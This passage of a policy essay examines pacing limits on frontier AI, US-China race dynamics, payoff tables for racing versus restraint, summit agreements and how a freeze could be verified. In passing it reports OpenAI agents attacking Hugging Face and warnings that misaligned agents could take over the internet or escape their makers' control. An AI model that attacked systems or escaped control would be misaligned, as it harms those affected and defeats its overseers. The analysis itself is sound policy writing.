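The type of limit also affects whether the leader keeps its lead. Suppose the leader scores 100 on a capability index and a follower scores 80. If both may gain at most ten points a year, the follower stays 20 points behind while the rule lasts. If the rule instead caps capability at 110, the leader reaches the cap and waits while the follower catches up. A waiting period that covers only models that advance the frontier, such as Anthropic's 14-day period, also favours followers, because their models are exempt until they match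 the leader's.

Helping followers catch up creates two risks. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader takes fewer precautions when its lead is small. With more companies at the frontier, there are also more that could make a serious mistake. Both risks are smaller if the limit binds every company that reaches the frontier.

Exempting small companies would be a mistake, since a criminal can misuse a dangerous model whether its maker has 50 employees or 5,000. It would be better to exempt models below a certain level of capability. Most start-ups build products on other companies' models and would never develop a model above that level. For the few that did, a public fund could pay for the evaluation, which would also make evaluators less dependent on the companies they examine.

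If developers adopted perplexity as the common measure and OpenAI kept the test data, its rivals would need OpenAI's permission to show that they were obeying the rule. An independent body could instead hold the data and keep it secret from all developers.

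## Rival countries and the fear of losing the lead

Even if Congress bound every American developer to the same limit, Chinese developers could ignore it. A slowdown across the whole American industry would then still be unilateral restraint, by a country instead of a company. The objection has three premises:

1. China would not slow down if the United States did.
2. China could then catch up and take the lead.
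3. A Chinese lead would be worse than the added risk of racing.

Anyone who accepts all three has a reason to oppose a slowdown that binds only Americans, but not one that binds both countries. President Trump opposes slowing down in general. In September he said the United States was ahead of China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

### Would China keep going?

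Chinese companies would probably keep going if American companies alone slowed down. They compete with one another as well as with the Americans, and the Chinese government showed no enthusiasm for Amodei's September proposal.

But developing AI quickly is different from racing to reach superintelligence before the United States. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find little public sign that China is in such a race. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people and organisations associated with the United States had constructed almost the entire story of a Chinese race for superintelligence. Much of the lobbying came from technology companies, which have an interest in lighter regulation. These findings are useful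 evidence about what China says and does in public, but a government could keep a serious programme secret.

Nobody has tested whether China would join a mutual slowdown, since the American government doesn't want one. President Xi Jinping told Trump in November that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Such statements are easy to make, but they give American negotiators something to build on.

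### Could China catch up?

The best open-weight models trail the frontier by roughly 4 to 10 months. Many of them are Chinese, so this lag is a fair guide to the gap between the countries, though it doesn't account for any stronger models that Chinese companies keep private.

The gap in chips looks much larger. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that China was trying to build its own chips and was "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). His government is defending its export controls, so his estimate isn't neutral. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence is the second-tier H200, and he said they had ordered few.

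A country that is years behind in chips can be only months behind in models. Its companies can use a larger number of weaker chips, rent better ones in foreign data centres, or train on the outputs of American models. These methods may be more useful for following closely than for taking the lead, because companies can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet.

### How much delay a lead can pay for

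Let L be the lead, measured in months of progress at the leader's full speed. If the leader advances at a fraction v of that speed for t months, and the rival at a fraction w, the lead becomes

L + (v − w) × t

A three-month pause cuts a six-month lead to three months if the rival's speed doesn't change. The table starts from the same six-month lead and shows how much the remaining lead depends on the rival's speed.

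| Rival's speed during the slowdown | Lead after a three-month pause | Length of pause that uses up the lead | Time at half speed that uses up the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half, because it loses access to chips | 4.5 months | 12 months | Never |
| Unchanged | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| One and a half times, because catching up gets easier | 1.5 months | 4 months | 6 months |

If the leader pauses, a rival that learns from it may speed up at first, because it has longer to study each model, but eventually it runs out of things to copy. A rival that does no research and reproduces everything six months late would be only three months behind after a three-month pause. Once it has copied the last model from before the pause, it has to wait three months for the next, and the lead grows back to six. Such a rival can catch up during a long pause but can't overtake. Chinese companies do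 their own research as well as copying, so American developers would probably lose some of their lead permanently if they paused.

If China's speed is unchanged, a six-month lead is too short for American developers to gain the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for and stay ahead. Suppose they worked at half speed for two years, which would delay dangerous models by a year. They would stay ahead only if China averaged less than three quarters of America's full speed. This calculation assumes steady speeds. If AI does more and more of the research, the country with the better models will also improve them faster, and lost months will be harder to win back.

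### Pacing at home and chip controls abroad

Amodei therefore combines pacing with measures to slow China down. The Indian Express reports that he wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips and the equipment to make them, and to act against smuggling, the use of overseas data centres, model theft and unauthorised distillation. In the formula, these measures reduce w so that the United States can accept a lower v. He argues that widening the American lead over the next three to five years could leave more room to negotiate limits.

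But he also warns that misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, an agreement that has to wait several years for a bigger lead may come too late.

TechRadar reports that Beijing dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world. From China's point of view, his plan means giving up the best chips, falling further behind and then negotiating from a weaker position. Amodei may be sincere about both safety and American leadership, but a Chinese official has good reason to suspect that safety is an excuse.

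Export controls also provoke retaliation. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions, including those on overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium and other critical minerals to the United States was due to expire later that month (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). The controls will become less effective if China learns to make competitive chips. The United States could offer to relax them in return for limits on AI development, but the extra chips would speed up China's AI development if it broke the deal.

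### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who co-wrote the growth model discussed earlier, made an influential case for racing in a 2024 essay. He believed that superintelligence would give a country a decisive economic and military advantage, and that an authoritarian government might use it to make its rule permanent. He also argued that a lead would help with safety, because the United States could "cash in" part of it to spend more time on alignment at the critical moment. It could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.

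Bessent likewise calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using. A country with no lead falls behind if it pauses.

But a lead reduces the risk only if somebody uses the extra time to make AI safer. Rendall and colleagues say that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would share its makers' goals. A government unwilling to give up any of its lead would take on the dangers of a race without the safety benefit. Aschenbrenner's plan also depends on China not attacking before the United States succeeds and not resisting American terms afterwards.

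Whether racing is better than slowing down and risking a Chinese lead depends on how much slowing down changes each danger and how bad a Chinese lead would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that slowing down cuts the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10% but raises the chance of a Chinese lead from 10% to 40%. Racing is then better only if a Chinese lead is more than a third as bad as a catastrophe. It might be that bad for someone who fears permanent totalitarian rule, but almost certainly isn't for someone who expects China to gain some commercial and military advantages that others can later match.

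### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is against a country's own interest. They first grant what supporters of a race usually assume: that AGI is feasible soon, that it gives its owner enough of an advantage to dominate the world, that national security depends on who gets it, and that some other country is racing or soon will be. They then adjust a table of one country's payoffs in three stages, warning that only the order of the figures matters.

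| Version | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Races are more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning is worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings more benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. The payoff when both countries race falls from 2 to 1 because of three downsides:

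- A race increases several dangers, and aligning AI with its makers' goals removes only one of them. People could still misuse it, start a war to stop a rival from getting it, or gradually hand over power to it. Repeated disruptions could also wear society down until it collapsed.
- Many of the remedies are social. Treaties, laws and new institutions take time, and better AI can't shorten that time indefinitely. Racing countries also keep secrets, which makes public debate harder.
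- Safety research becomes less useful. There is little point in discovering that a model is dangerous if the developer can't afford to stop. Researchers also have less time to learn from each generation of models.

Winning is worth less in the third version because a small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone. To dominate a rival, a country might need AI at capability level 30 while the rival is still at 15. Rivals can also steal the leader's models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies' security at about level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five can withstand the most determined efforts of a well-resourced state. Rapid self-improvement by AI could produce a much larger lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its systems.

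They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy at this point, but a country still never does worse by racing. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 whether or not it races. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Their case therefore depends on the last row, where successful cooperation raises the payoff for mutual restraint to 5 and creates an assurance game. With these figures, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least one third likely to do the same. People who doubt that China would keep an agreement will reject the assumption that cooperation succeeds.

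The best answer to them is that China's choice depends partly on what the United States does. If the United States races, Chinese leaders are more likely to decide that they must race too, so believing there is a race can create one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless.

The answer to that depends on whether losing is worse than both countries racing. In the table it is, since losing is worth 0 and a mutual race 1. But someone who thinks a race will probably end in extinction would put the mutual race below 0, and then holding back is best whatever the rival does. The researcher Katja Grace made a similar argument in Time in 2023, saying that one side can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of this one may be the AI itself. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice, where one person sprints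 for the riches on the far shore because somebody less careful might do it first.

### War, and a belief that defeats itself

The triple-risk paper divides the dangers of racing into losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also co-wrote this paper, so it isn't independent support for their earlier argument, but it covers war in more detail. Countries can't measure the military value of one another's AI as easily as they can count one another's missiles, so each side might expect to win a war. Secret cyberattacks could make this worse, because a government might enter a crisis without knowing that its systems were already compromised. Leaders with less time to decide might also let AI control more of a nuclear response.

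Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a country would start a war specifically to stop a rival's AI programme. Leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and leaders might do so again if they saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan makes a crisis more likely because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already disputed.

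Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the belief that justifies racing to build superintelligence, that it will let the winner dominate the world, also makes racing dangerous. If the belief is right, a country that is losing would have a strong reason to attack before its rival wins. A system able to defeat a nuclear power may also be able to escape its makers' control, especially if they built it in a hurry. If they do control it, whoever gives it orders could become a dictator at home. Someone who expects superintelligence to be much less powerful has less to fear from the race, but also much less reason to enter it.

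This is a strong objection to racing for national security. But losing is still dangerous, and a government that expects its rival to race regardless may think it has no good choice. The argument is most useful as a reason for both governments to negotiate, since each should see the same danger in winning.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. China confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly the same, though the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".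 The channel is useful only if a company notices an incident and tells its government. OpenAI missed several warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face, so any report through such a channel might have come only after the damage was done.

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share good practice for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent reported afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Trump said that safety measures "at least on a minimal basis" would be positive, but that he and Xi had not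 discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

None of these agreements limits the speed of AI development. A country could develop AI as fast as possible and still have an officer approve every attack. At the same summit, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. He and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

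### A negotiated freeze and how to check it

Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, wants the two countries to go much further. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* describes her proposal for a negotiated freeze on training and releasing new models until both governments can ensure that leading AI cannot overtake human control. She still wants the United States to win the race if it can do so safely.

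If the United States and China both obeyed a freeze, the United States would keep its whole lead, because v and w would both be zero. China might refuse for that reason, since it would have to stay in second place until the freeze ended, and the condition for ending it could take years to meet. A long freeze would also have to include more than two countries, because others could catch up in the meantime. A researcher at an institute backed by the United Arab Emirates told NPR that the institute's model was about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

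Amodei says an agreement with China needs either "ironclad verifiability" or terms so limited that cheating would not threaten a country's survival. The size of the lead partly determines how quickly inspectors must catch cheating. If the United States led by six months, three months of secret full-speed training by China would cut that lead to three months, while the same cheating by the United States would extend it to nine. The leader can therefore tolerate slower detection than the follower, which has no lead to protect it.

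Large training runs still need big data centres, which are relatively easy to find. Inspectors would have to tell whether the chips were training a new model or serving customers, without learning military or commercial secrets. They would also need access to data centres abroad, since companies can rent chips there. The threshold for inspection would have to fall as algorithms improved. Countries would need a penalty for cheating that outweighed the gain. Severe economic sanctions are the obvious candidate, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum found few concrete proposals.

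Narrower agreements would be easier to check. Amodei suggests starting with mandatory tests before release and a ban on AI help with biological weapons. Foreign experts could test a released model themselves. A shared speed limit on self-improvement would be much harder to check, because it would need foreign evaluators inside each country's leading laboratories, which both governments would probably resist.

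Some cooperation needs no inspections. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet bomb that was stolen or set off by accident would have endangered Americans too. Countries could share alignment methods for the same reason, though some methods might also make a rival's models more useful.

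If cooperation failed, countries might try to hold one another back by force. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a theory of how this could work, called mutual assured AI malfunction. Under it, any country that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with missiles. The threat might delay superintelligence, but only if every government understood and believed it. Better security could make sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective, leaving only missiles. Any delay would probably be temporary, because attacks on data centres would not stop people from finding better algorithms. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that either such threats or a race could lead to nuclear war, and they don't know which is more likely to do so.
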